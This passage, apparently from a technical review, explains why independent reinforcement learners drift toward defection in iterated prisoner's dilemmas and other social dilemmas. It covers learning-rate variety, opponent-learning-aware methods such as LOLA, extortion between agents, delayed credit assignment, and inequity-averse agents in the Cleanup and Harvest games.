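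The population then moved slowly towards generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives a fixed share of defections, here just under half. At that share, each agent's degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, so its partners earn the same whatever they do and no one has a reason to change. If agents forgive more than this, their partners gain by defecting, which pushes forgiveness back down. In the running example, the balance would come when agents forgive about two in three defections, the same limit that Glynatsi and colleagues derived.

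So both populations defected first, and only one recovered. Nowak and Sigmund saw the same order in 1992 in populations that change by imitation. As McAvoy and colleagues describe it, those populations went from random strategies to always defect, then to tit-for-tat and finally to generous tit-for-tat. Seeing early defection in two such different processes supports the idea that it comes from the mix of partners and not from a peculiarity of one learning rule.

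### Why slow learners matter

Variety in learning rates helps because of the agents that react late, even though fast learners become defectors sooner.

At the start, the average partner cooperates about half the time, so both p and q affect an agent's payoff. A fast learner lowers both, so its p is already low when q reaches its minimum. A slow learner barely changes until most of the population is defecting, and by then the gradient has changed direction. Against partners that always defect except for the occasional slip, x₂ is 0.001. The formulas above then make q fall 999 times as fast as p, because an agent that almost never sees cooperation gains almost nothing by changing how it responds to it. A slow learner that started with a high p can therefore stop forgiving defection while still returning cooperation, which leaves it close to tit-for-tat.

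Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates at the start of the unforgiving phase. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave it equal and sufficiently low rates, and the uniform population still ended at always defect after they gave it varied rates. Variation in learning rates matters during the collapse, when it determines which strategies survive.

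Surprisingly, the uniform population entered the unforgiving phase with a higher average p, but it lacked agents with a very high p. The gradient formula shows why these agents matter. For an agent with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9, one equally reciprocal partner has as much influence as about 42 unconditional defectors, because the two can sustain long runs of mutual cooperation. For an agent that always defects, the same partner has only as much influence as one and a half defectors. A few strong reciprocators can therefore keep each other reciprocating in a population where almost everyone else still learns to defect.

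Wolfe and Plotkin proved that some distributions of p in the unforgiving phase must lead to always defect, and the uniform population met their condition by step 1,900. They also proved a condition for reaching tit-for-tat, but it holds only if agents are not allowed to become more forgiving, and the varied population had left the unforgiving phase before meeting it. The evidence for the varied population's recovery therefore comes only from the simulation.

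Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found a similar role for unforgiving reciprocators in evolving populations. They studied extortioners, strategies that give a partner a reason to cooperate but take the larger share of the gains. In the game considered here, a reactive player that never forgives and has a degree of reciprocity between c/b and 1 is an extortioner. When they excluded extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell, and large populations almost never became cooperative.

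Varied learning rates also helped populations recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin moved random groups of agents away from generous tit-for-tat in 500 populations with varied learning rates and 500 with uniform ones. All the varied populations returned to a state in which every agent reliably reciprocated cooperation, but none of the uniform populations did.

The advantage of varied learning rates depends on the payoffs. In further runs with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and populations with more varied learning rates could cooperate at lower values of b/c. The main experiment used b/c = 2, so a population with equal learning rates might do better at the running example's ratio of 3.

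### Noise, changing partners and longer memory

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents use exact gradients, but a reinforcement learner has to estimate the effect of its strategy from the rewards it receives, so its updates are noisy. On average, these updates still move it towards defection at first, but the noise can change the strategy it eventually learns. When Wolfe and Plotkin added random noise to every update, a population with equal learning rates also reached something close to generous tit-for-tat.

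Nearly all isolated pairs ended in defection, even with noise. A population probably has an advantage because it is likely to contain some reciprocators, while a pair may have none. But the pairs also had less noise than the populations, so the number of agents may not explain the whole difference.

McAvoy and colleagues had already found that changing partners can help cooperation, even with equal learning rates. They simulated 1,000 gradient learners with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When agents kept the same partner, most pairs ended near mutual defection. When each agent got a new random partner before every update, the average payoff fell at first and then climbed to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. The researchers explain the early fall in much the same way, saying that most agents are likely to meet partners that "cannot elicit cooperation". Once defection is common, the few agents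 near tit-for-tat begin to draw others towards cooperation.

This population may have recovered when Wolfe and Plotkin's uniform population did not because of how agents combine what they learn from different partners. If an agent that always defects learns from one partner at a time, an unresponsive partner can't make it any less cooperative, but a reciprocator can still make it more cooperative. If it averages over all its partners before changing its strategy, the unresponsive majority can cancel out the reciprocators' effect. The two studies also used different payoffs, so this may not be the only reason.

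McAvoy and colleagues also tried a cruder learning rule, in which an agent tests a small random change to its strategy against its current partner and keeps the change if its payoff improves. Populations still reached good outcomes, so the recovery doesn't require exact gradients. But some agents must be reciprocators at the start. McAvoy and colleagues point out that if every agent began by always defecting, changing partners would not help. The same should hold if every agent began by choosing each move at random, because their degree of reciprocity would be 0 and slow learners would have no reciprocity to preserve. Random strategies are therefore a more hopeful starting point than the random moves with which many Q-learners begin.

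Reactive strategies are also a small part of the strategies available to agents that remember one round, and they exclude Pavlov and grim trigger. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* examined a grid of 6,561 strategies that can use both players' last moves. The benefit was ten times the cost, which makes the dilemma very mild. Even so, in a population of identical players, selection initially reduced cooperation for 4,677 of these strategies and increased it for 1,876.

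With this wider range of strategies, whether cooperation initially rises or falls is a less reliable guide to the outcome. In a population of identical reactive players, cooperation either rises throughout or falls throughout, but it can change direction several times when strategies also use the player's own last move. These results are a reason not to treat c/b as a universal threshold, although they concern evolution in identical populations and don't establish how a mixed population of learners would behave.

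A learner with a longer memory can adapt to its current partner instead of responding to the average one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents whose neural networks took in the whole history of a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against partners with fixed, randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, including when they used a standard policy-gradient method that treats other agents as part of the environment.

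This is compatible with the idea that random partners teach defection, because these agents could work out during a game how a partner responded, then cooperate with responsive partners and defect against the rest. Weis and colleagues argue that this adaptability leads to cooperation. An agent that adapts within a game gives other learners a reason to influence it, and when two such agents each try to get the other to cooperate, both become more cooperative.

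Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers told agents at the start of each game what kind of partner they had. These agents learned mutual defection even though they met the same variety of partners, so meeting some reciprocators was not enough to produce cooperation. In the other, agents trained only against another learner, without the fixed partners, and also ended in mutual defection.

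## Partners that learn at the same time

Early in training, an agent's partner moves more or less at random and doesn't respond to what the agent does. But the partner is learning too, and could later become responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With two independent learners this usually doesn't happen. A common explanation is non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment keeps changing as its partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that the agent also influences this change, because the others learn from games in which it took part.

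When the partner changes, an agent's estimates go out of date. A Q-value is in effect a weighted average of past outcomes, and with α = 0.1 about half the weight falls on the last seven updates. Those updates are recent if the agent takes the action constantly. But an agent that has stopped cooperating updates its estimate for cooperation only when it explores, so the estimate may reflect how the partner behaved much earlier in training. If the partner has become more reciprocal since then, the agent will be slow to learn this.

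### Two learners drifting together

Two learners with perfectly current information can also end up defecting. Suppose that both players in the running example have reactive strategies and start at p = q = 0.5, which means that they cooperate half the time whatever the other does. At every moment, each moves p and q along the exact gradient of its own long-run payoff. The table follows the pair as cooperation declines. (The figures are a calculation from the gradient formulas in the previous section.)

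| How often each player cooperates | p (after cooperation) | q (after defection) | Degree of reciprocity, d | Effect of one more unit of cooperation on a player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.79 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

At the start neither player responds to the other, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the full 1, and both players reduce p and q. Each then meets defection more often than cooperation, so its reply to defection affects its payoff more than its reply to cooperation does, and q falls faster than p. The gap between them, d, grows, and the players become somewhat reciprocal without having gained anything from reciprocity.

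Cooperation would become worthwhile at d = 1/3, but q reaches 0 when d is only 0.29. Neither player then cooperates, so neither has any cooperation to return. If the players occasionally cooperate by accident, each still loses a little by returning the other's cooperation, so p gradually falls too, and d returns to 0. Both players have correctly followed their own interests at every step, and neither has ever met a partner that made cooperation worthwhile.

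As long as defection earns more than cooperation, the pair moves along the curve (1 − d)² + (1 − p − q)² = 1 whatever the exact payoffs, but the payoffs determine how far it gets. If b were only slightly larger, at more than about 3.4 times c, the players would reach the threshold while they still cooperated now and then, and the drift would stop there. A partner frozen at p = q = 0.5 would be worse for reciprocity than one that learns, because the learner would lower its own p and q at the same rate and d would stay at 0.

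### What an independent learner's update leaves out

Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be agent 1's expected total discounted reward. An independent policy-gradient learner takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises V¹ fastest:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

This update treats θ² as a constant. But agent 2 is about to change θ², and the direction of that change depends on how agent 1 behaves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an independent learner about to take a step Δθ² = η ∇θ² V²(θ¹, θ²), and it tries to maximise its reward after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). For a small step, this is approximately V¹ plus the product of Δθ² and the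 gradient of V¹ with respect to θ². Since Δθ² depends on θ¹, the update gains a second term:

$$\delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\bigr)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The factor in brackets measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's parameters change, and the other measures how agent 1's parameters alter the partner's next update.

In the running example, this term pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat. Suppose the parameters are p and q, and both agents start at 0.5 again. The ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both of agent 1's parameters. A small rise in either of the partner's parameters makes the partner cooperate more in about half the rounds, which raises agent 1's payoff by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit of change. The partner's own two gradients add up to b d₁ − c, where d₁ is agent 1's degree of reciprocity, so raising p₁ increases their sum by 3 per unit and raising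 q₁ reduces it by 3. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 and by η gives an extra 4.5η for p₁ and −4.5η for q₁. Agent 1 becomes less forgiving with or without this term, but if η is above 1/9 it also becomes more likely to return cooperation, whereas an independent learner becomes less likely to do so.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on an iterated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Agents could respond to both players' last moves and had exact gradients. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. Both kinds of agent played the same game with the same memory, so the extra term accounts for the difference. The gap was nearly as large when the agents estimated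 gradients from sampled games.

A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner averaged a reward of −1.28, and its partner averaged −1.54. Both did better than independent learners paired with each other, so an agent doesn't have to sacrifice its own reward to influence its partner in this game.

The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to their partner's parameters. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

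LOLA's assumption about the partner is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, since neither is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Meulemans and colleagues found that this can undo LOLA's benefit. When they let LOLA agents look ahead several of the partner's updates instead of one, the agents cooperated if they looked only a few updates ahead but earned low rewards if they looked many ahead.

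The low rewards came from extortion, which gives a partner a reason to cooperate but takes most of the gain. In the running example, a player with p = 0.6 and q = 0 is an extortioner. Its partner earns 1.8 per round by always cooperating, compared with 1 by always defecting, but the extortioner earns 3.4 when the partner always cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new independent learner against it. The policy extorted the learner. When two agents both demand the larger share, they both do badly.

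The proposed explanation for the look-ahead's effect involves the imaginary partner in the LOLA calculation, which starts with the real partner's parameters and then takes independent learning steps. After a few steps it still resembles the real partner, which is hard to extort, but after many steps it has become a compliant learner unlike the real partner. Adding more of the ordinary gradient improved the results with long look-aheads, as this explanation predicts.

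### Learners with a fixed partner

A direct way to test how much non-stationarity matters is to stop the partner from learning. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, and against other Q-learners. The learners differed in how many past rounds they could use, how long they kept exploring, and whether they stored what they learned in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from round to round.

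Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which in the running example with γ = 0.9 means always cooperating. Because tit-for-tat forgives, a learner could also alternate between defection and cooperation, but that is worth only 21, while steady cooperation is worth 30. Performance against another learner was inconsistent, according to the summary in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996). Learners with tables, longer histories and longer exploration did best, but all of them had difficulties.

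At least part of this contrast is to be expected, because the convergence guarantee for Q-learning doesn't cover a partner that is still learning. The guarantee also requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action, as Tillett notes in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tit-for-tat meets both conditions if the learner remembers its own last move. But tit-for-tat is both fixed and reciprocal, so the experiment changed two things at once. Sandholm and Crites wrote that learners were harder partners because they kept adapting and because they started without any policy designed to encourage cooperation.

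Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, separated the two by training a selfish learner in the Coin Game against three "teachers" with fixed policies. Whatever the learner did, one teacher took only coins of its own colour and another took every coin it could, while the third reciprocated.

The third teacher was a version of tit-for-tat for games in which cooperation takes many moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich built it from two trained policies, one that maximises both players' combined reward and one that maximises the teacher's own. The teacher starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner defects, the teacher simulates the game with and without the defection to estimate how much the partner gained. Once the partner's total gain passes a threshold, the teacher switches to the selfish policy until the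 partner loses more than it gained, then returns to the cooperative one.

The table shows what a learner can earn from each teacher, using average totals from separate matches between trained policies.

| Teacher's policy | Partner's total from cooperating | Partner's total from taking every coin | What the learner learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 109 | To take every coin |
| Always defect | −56 | 2 | To take every coin, but slowly |
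| Reciprocate | 65 | 32 | To cooperate |

All three teachers were stationary, but only one produced cooperation, so a stationary partner is not enough. The learner cooperated when the partner's responses made cooperation the more profitable policy, as the reciprocity threshold predicts. The experiment also shows that the learner could learn cooperation in this game.

*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) reports the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. The agents used deep Q-learning for 200,000 games of ten rounds, with 15 runs per condition. When the agents could not leave each other, a fixed tit-for-tat partner led to mutual cooperation in most runs. Learners exploited a partner that always cooperated, and two learners ended in mutual defection.

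### Partners that adapt within a game

Learners can cooperate with fixed tit-for-tat partners, but researchers programmed those partners to reciprocate. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues had to develop a responsive policy themselves. They trained against a mix of other learners and fixed strategies and came to cooperate with each other.

Their game also had b = 2 and c = 1. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future rewards. They devised the other, in which a neural network learns to predict moves and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts the agent towards moves with higher predicted returns. Agents converged to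 cooperation with both methods, over 10 runs each.

The agents defected with both methods in the two control experiments. In one, agents knew whom they were facing because each received a fixed partner's five probabilities at the start of the game, or a row of zeros if the partner was a learner. In the other, there were no fixed partners. With the predictive method, removing them also meant changing the initial training data from games between random strategies to purely random moves, so that comparison changed two things. The actor-critic comparison changed only the partners and gave the same result.

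Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps, and they tested each one separately:

1. **Adapting to the partner.** They trained an agent only against fixed random strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extorting an adaptive partner.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since an agent that looks for the best reply will cooperate with a partner that makes cooperation pay, even on unfair terms.
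3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two extorting agents and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game. Changes to the networks between games then reinforced the shift.

The last step is surprising, because two LOLA agents with long look-aheads also tried to extort each other and did badly. The reciprocity threshold helps explain how extortion can lead to cooperation. The extortioner with p = 0.6 and q = 0 has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, well above 1/3, so its partner gains by cooperating more, even if that partner is also an extortioner. If two copies of it play each other and both follow the ordinary gradient, they only defect at first, since neither forgives. Each then gains by forgiving more and, once some cooperation appears, by returning it more often. By the same formulas as before, the pair ends in full cooperation, with each player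 always returning cooperation and forgiving 40% of defections. If they initially returned cooperation less than about 53% of the time, they would stall before reaching full cooperation. This outcome depends on each extortioner adjusting to the other as it is, rather than to an imagined partner that will give in.

The evidence for the third step is weaker for actor-critic agents. In five runs, pairs of extorting agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The fixed partners in the full experiment may help prevent this by giving agents a continuing reason to adapt. Early in that experiment's training, agents of both kinds tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and cooperation increased as the game went on. They mostly defected against fixed partners that did not reciprocate.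 This fits the three-step account but doesn't prove that extortion caused the eventual cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues had already proposed this account for agents that can observe their partners learning. Their "learning-aware" agents remember every game in a series played with the same partner, who updates its policy after each game. Even if such an agent starts by always defecting, it learns to extort an independent learner. When two agents that have learned to extort train together, they become cooperative.

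In 32 runs with exact gradients, groups containing both learning-aware agents and independent learners reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue that learning-aware agents update only after a whole series of games, so in a group made up only of them, no agent can observe or influence another's learning between games. Their updates after the series make the problem non-stationary again. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, every learner fills both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, so others can influence it, and its network changes slowly between games, which lets it learn how to influence others.

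Meulemans and colleagues also showed why an agent that learns from experience instead of exact gradients might miss its influence on a partner. The partner usually updates from a batch of B games, so one move in one game has an effect of roughly 1/B on the update. But the update changes the partner's behaviour in all B games, so the total effect on later rewards doesn't shrink as the batch grows. The researchers' method credits each move with later rewards from the whole batch. With an older method that gave too much weight to the current game, every agent in a mixed group ended up defecting.

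The results were similar in a two-player game in which apples grow faster if an agent cleans a polluted river. Each agent would rather harvest while the other cleans, and can temporarily freeze the other with a beam. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and used the beam less than agents trained with the older methods.

### How much a changing partner explains

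Several experiments show that simultaneous learning doesn't by itself favour defection. Barto's project also trained controllers for four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, with one controller per elevator and all of them learning at once. The two learning systems made average waits about 1% and 5% shorter than the best conventional algorithm the researchers tested. The controllers all received the same reward, so none could gain at another's expense, and they learned to work together even though their partners' behaviour kept changing.

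In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. Foerster and colleagues found that independent learners never converged in this game. Each adopted a nearly predictable strategy that the other could learn to exploit, and their rewards varied far more than those of LOLA agents. The changing partner made learning unstable without moving it in any lasting direction.

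In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs determine whether learners move toward cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that could respond to the previous round, and started every game as if both players had just cooperated. Even with these advantages, pairs cooperated reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did. Both partners were learning in every run, so non-stationarity cannot explain why some pairs cooperated and others defected.

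An agent quickly learns to defect even if its partner keeps acting randomly, so early defection doesn't require a changing partner. Simultaneous learning does more to explain why defection lasts. If the partner's initial policy never changed, the agent would never have a reason to stop defecting, but a partner that learns could start to reciprocate, which would change the agent's best reply. With two ordinary learners, the same early rewards push both away from cooperation before either becomes responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

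## Rewards that arrive late or depend on both players

Even a partner that rewards cooperation won't change a learner's behaviour unless the learner can connect the reward to the move that earned it. This is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which action, and whose, produced a reward. In the running example, defecting earns the extra 1 immediately. The benefit of cooperating is harder to trace to the learner's own move because it comes later and also depends on the partner's moves.

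### A cost that comes one round later

Suppose a learner has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner and defects once. It gets 4 instead of 3. In the next round the learner cooperates again but the partner defects in return, so the learner gets 0 instead of 3. After that, both cooperate. The defection gains 1 now and loses 3 one round later, so it increases the learner's discounted return only if 1 is greater than 3γ, which means the discount factor γ is below 1/3.

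Defecting forever has the same threshold. It is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), which is more than the 3/(1 − γ) from steady cooperation only if γ is below 1/3. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if γ is above c/b, and otherwise to always defect. Cooperation between two Pavlov players requires a higher γ. After one of them defects, both defect for a round, so the defector gets 1 instead of 3. Because this later loss is only 2, γ has to be above 1/2.

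Researchers usually set γ at 0.9 or higher, so a learner with correct values would cooperate with either partner. But it has to learn those values first. Suppose all its Q-values start at 0, and its state is its own last move, which is all the information it needs against tit-for-tat. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it also updates every value at once with a learning rate of 1.

The first update includes only the immediate rewards. If the partner is about to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4. If the partner is about to defect, they are worth 0 and 1. The second update adds the best value available in the next round, multiplied by 0.9. Cooperating with a partner that is about to cooperate is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, while defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. Cooperating stays ahead by 1.7 in every later update.

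Even against tit-for-tat, defection looks better at first, but a delay of one round shouldn't mislead a learner for long. Longer delays are more serious because this kind of Q-learning carries a loss back only one step per update, and discounting shrinks the loss more the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for long games, an immediate gain of 1 outweighs a loss of 3 that comes more than 109 steps later. A higher γ would give later losses more weight, although Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents sometimes defected more.

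### A partner that retaliates by learning

A tit-for-tat partner retaliates against defection within the same game. A partner with no memory of past moves can't do that, but it can still learn to stop cooperating, which lowers the learner's reward in later episodes.

Suppose each episode is a single round, and the partner is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1. It estimates the value of cooperating at 2.0 and of defecting at 1.9, so it cooperates. If the learner also cooperates, the partner gets 3 and its estimate for cooperating rises to 2.1. If the learner defects, the partner gets 0, its estimate for cooperating falls to 1.8, and it defects in the next episode. As long as the partner keeps defecting, either action earns the learner 3 less per episode than the same action would if the partner cooperated.

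The learner's return includes none of this loss, because it only counts rewards from the current episode. By that measure, defecting earned 4 and cooperating would have earned 3. Raising γ can't correct the mistake, because γ only weights rewards within an episode.

Anastassacos and colleagues likewise argue that, in social dilemmas generally, part of an action's true return comes from what other agents learn from it. An agent can value the action correctly only if those consequences appear in its own record of play. This is hard to arrange without knowing when and how the others learn. The learning-aware agents and LOLA agents in the previous section avoid this problem because they account for their partners' learning.

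### Values that average over the partner

An independent learner keeps one value for cooperating, averaged over whatever its partner did each time. The table shows how that average changes in a single round of the running example. The last column gives the value an agent would store for mutual cooperation if it kept a separate value for each combination of moves.

| How often the partner cooperates | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting | Joint value of mutual cooperation |
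|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3 |

With a partner that rarely cooperates, the learner values cooperating at only 0.3. That value averages a few rewards of 3 with many of 0, and it doesn't show which of the partner's moves produced which rewards. A joint table would hold four values, one for each pair of moves (3, 0, 4 and 1), and they would stay the same if the partner's behaviour changed.

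Joint values wouldn't make the agent cooperate in this game, though, because defecting still earns 1 more whichever move the partner makes. Averaging over the partner's moves causes more harm in the stag hunt. With a partner that cooperates 10% of the time, hunting the stag averages 0.4 and hunting the hare averages 1.2, while a joint table would show that hunting the stag together earns 4, the highest payoff in the game. Researchers call a good joint outcome that a learner can miss in this way a shadowed equilibrium.

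According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), credit assignment is easier when an agent's reward depends less on what others do. This favours defection in many games. In the harvesting game, for example, an agent that takes an apple is rewarded whatever the others do, while the reward for leaving one depends on their behaviour.

An agent that keeps joint values has to observe everyone's actions and store a value for every combination. With two possible actions each, that means 4 values for two agents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

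### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each of k players can contribute an amount c to a common pool. The game multiplies the total by a factor r, which is between 1 and k, and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With c = 1 and r = 3, each contribution produces 3 for the group, but the contributor gets back only 3/k.

| Group size | Contributor's share of the 3 | Contributor's net loss | Typical variation caused by the others |
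|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The last column, calculated from the rules of the game, is the standard deviation of the learner's reward if each of the others contributes half the time. In a group of five, the learner's share of its own contribution equals this standard deviation. In a group of thirty, the share is only about a third of it, so the learner needs many more rounds to detect the share. The net loss from contributing grows from two-thirds of the standard deviation to more than three times the standard deviation. A larger group therefore makes it harder for the learner to detect the benefit of contributing, but easier to learn that contributing lowers its reward overall.

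Delayed consequences shrink in the same way. Geng and colleagues studied a version of this game in which the multiplier can fall. After each round in the good state, the group moves to a degraded state with probability equal to the fraction of players who defected. It returns only after a round in which everyone cooperates.

Suppose the multiplier is 4 in the good state and 2 in the degraded one, with c = 1 and γ = 0.9. A lone defector in the good state keeps its contribution of 1 but loses the 4/k it would have got back from it. It also causes degradation with probability 1/k, which would reduce its payoff in the next round by 2. Defecting is therefore better if 1 − 4/k > 0.9 × 2/k, which means k > 5.8, so cooperation is stable in a group of five but not in a group of six. When Geng and colleagues simulated Q-learners on networks, cooperation took hold where the groups were smaller.

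*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) points out that the variance of policy-gradient updates also grows with the number of agents, which can prevent learning from converging.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested the delay explanation in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They used two games in which five agents move around a map for 1,000 steps and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Agents can also fine each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

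In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a separate body of water is clean enough. The water starts out too dirty for any apples to grow, and waste keeps appearing. Cleaning earns no reward and requires an agent to leave the field, and any agent in the field can collect the resulting apples.

Harvest resembles the apple game that Perolat and colleagues used. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of regrowing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, a 0.5% chance if one is, and no chance if none are. With γ = 0.99, the next apple on a spot is worth about 0.83 of an apple now at the 5% rate and 0.33 at the 0.5% rate, if the same agent collects it. If all five agents are equally likely to get there first, these values fall to about 0.17 and 0.07. In a dense patch, competition reduces the value of waiting much more than the delay does.

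The selfish agents used A3C, a policy-gradient method, and failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues then trained agents with an aversion to inequity, which subtracts penalties from each agent's own reward:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{w_{\text{behind}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{w_{\text{ahead}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

Here N is the number of agents, r is the reward from the game, and e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards in which older rewards count for less. The formula uses running totals because agents rarely collect apples at the same moment. The first penalty applies when an agent is behind others, the second when it is ahead. Weights of 5 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead gave the best results.

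An agent that collects apples while others clean soon gets ahead of them, so the second penalty begins almost at once. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with this penalty found solutions in which two of them cleaned regularly. In Harvest, this penalty helped only a little. The penalty for being behind worked much better there because it made fining others worthwhile. An agent whose running total is 10 below one rival's and level with everyone else's loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 per step. Fining the rival lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and takes 50 off the rival's total, which ends the penalty. A single agent of this kind could make the whole group harvest sustainably, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

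Jaques and colleagues later compared total group rewards in the two games. Their figures appear below with those of Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), who studied the same games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (Wang and colleagues) | about 0 | about 400 |
| Selfish (Jaques and colleagues) | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to inequity (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |

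The two sets of selfish agents differ noticeably, so the exact size of the improvement depends on the implementation. Wang and colleagues say that a group in Harvest gets 400 apples if everyone collects as fast as possible.

### Better credit or a different reward?

Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties work by giving agents an early signal of a loss that would otherwise come much later. To test this, they delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared, so these agents learn poorly from late penalties. But the penalties also change how much the agents gain by defecting, so the test doesn't show that the real consequences would have deterred them if they had come sooner.

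The change can be large. If the running total keeps 97.5% of its value at each step, the rate Wang and colleagues used, and γ is 0.99, an agent that stays ahead of all four others earns 1 for each apple but loses about 1.4 in discounted penalties. It does better to leave the apple, even if taking it has no effect on future growth.

The researchers' theoretical argument works without any delay. Suppose that in a large group every defector loses w times the difference between its payoff and the group's average. This penalty changes the game itself, because defecting now yields a lower payoff than cooperating once the fraction of cooperators exceeds 1/w. With w = 2, that requires more than half the group to cooperate.

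Other results suggest that selfish agents would defect in these games even with perfect credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues restricted the game so that some agents had to defect and others had to cooperate, then measured what they earned. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), these experiments showed that an agent in Cleanup earned more by defecting when the other four cooperated. By contrast, Perolat and colleagues' lone harvester learned to harvest sustainably despite delayed rewards.

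Jaques and colleagues changed the agents' incentives but left the rewards delayed. They gave each agent its own reward plus a weighted share of everyone else's, which made its reward depend even more on what others did. Group rewards still rose in both games, but the outcomes were very unequal. In Cleanup, whenever the group scored more than 20, at least one agent failed to earn a positive reward of its own.

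Wang and colleagues gave each agent a small neural network that converted information about everyone's recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent, and used evolution to select the networks. When they grouped agents at random and selected networks for the individual agent's own score, the networks made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. When all five players shared one network, selected for the group's total score, they did about as well as the inequity-averse agents. These results suggest that slow feedback was not the only obstacle. If it had been, a network that helped its own agent learn about late rewards should have raised that agent's score and been selected.

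In another experiment, the researchers put agents that had recently cooperated in the same groups, so cooperating led to better partners in later episodes. Without the extra rewards, the agents still did no better than the selfish baseline, because the return for the episode in which an agent cooperated didn't include the benefit of having better partners later.

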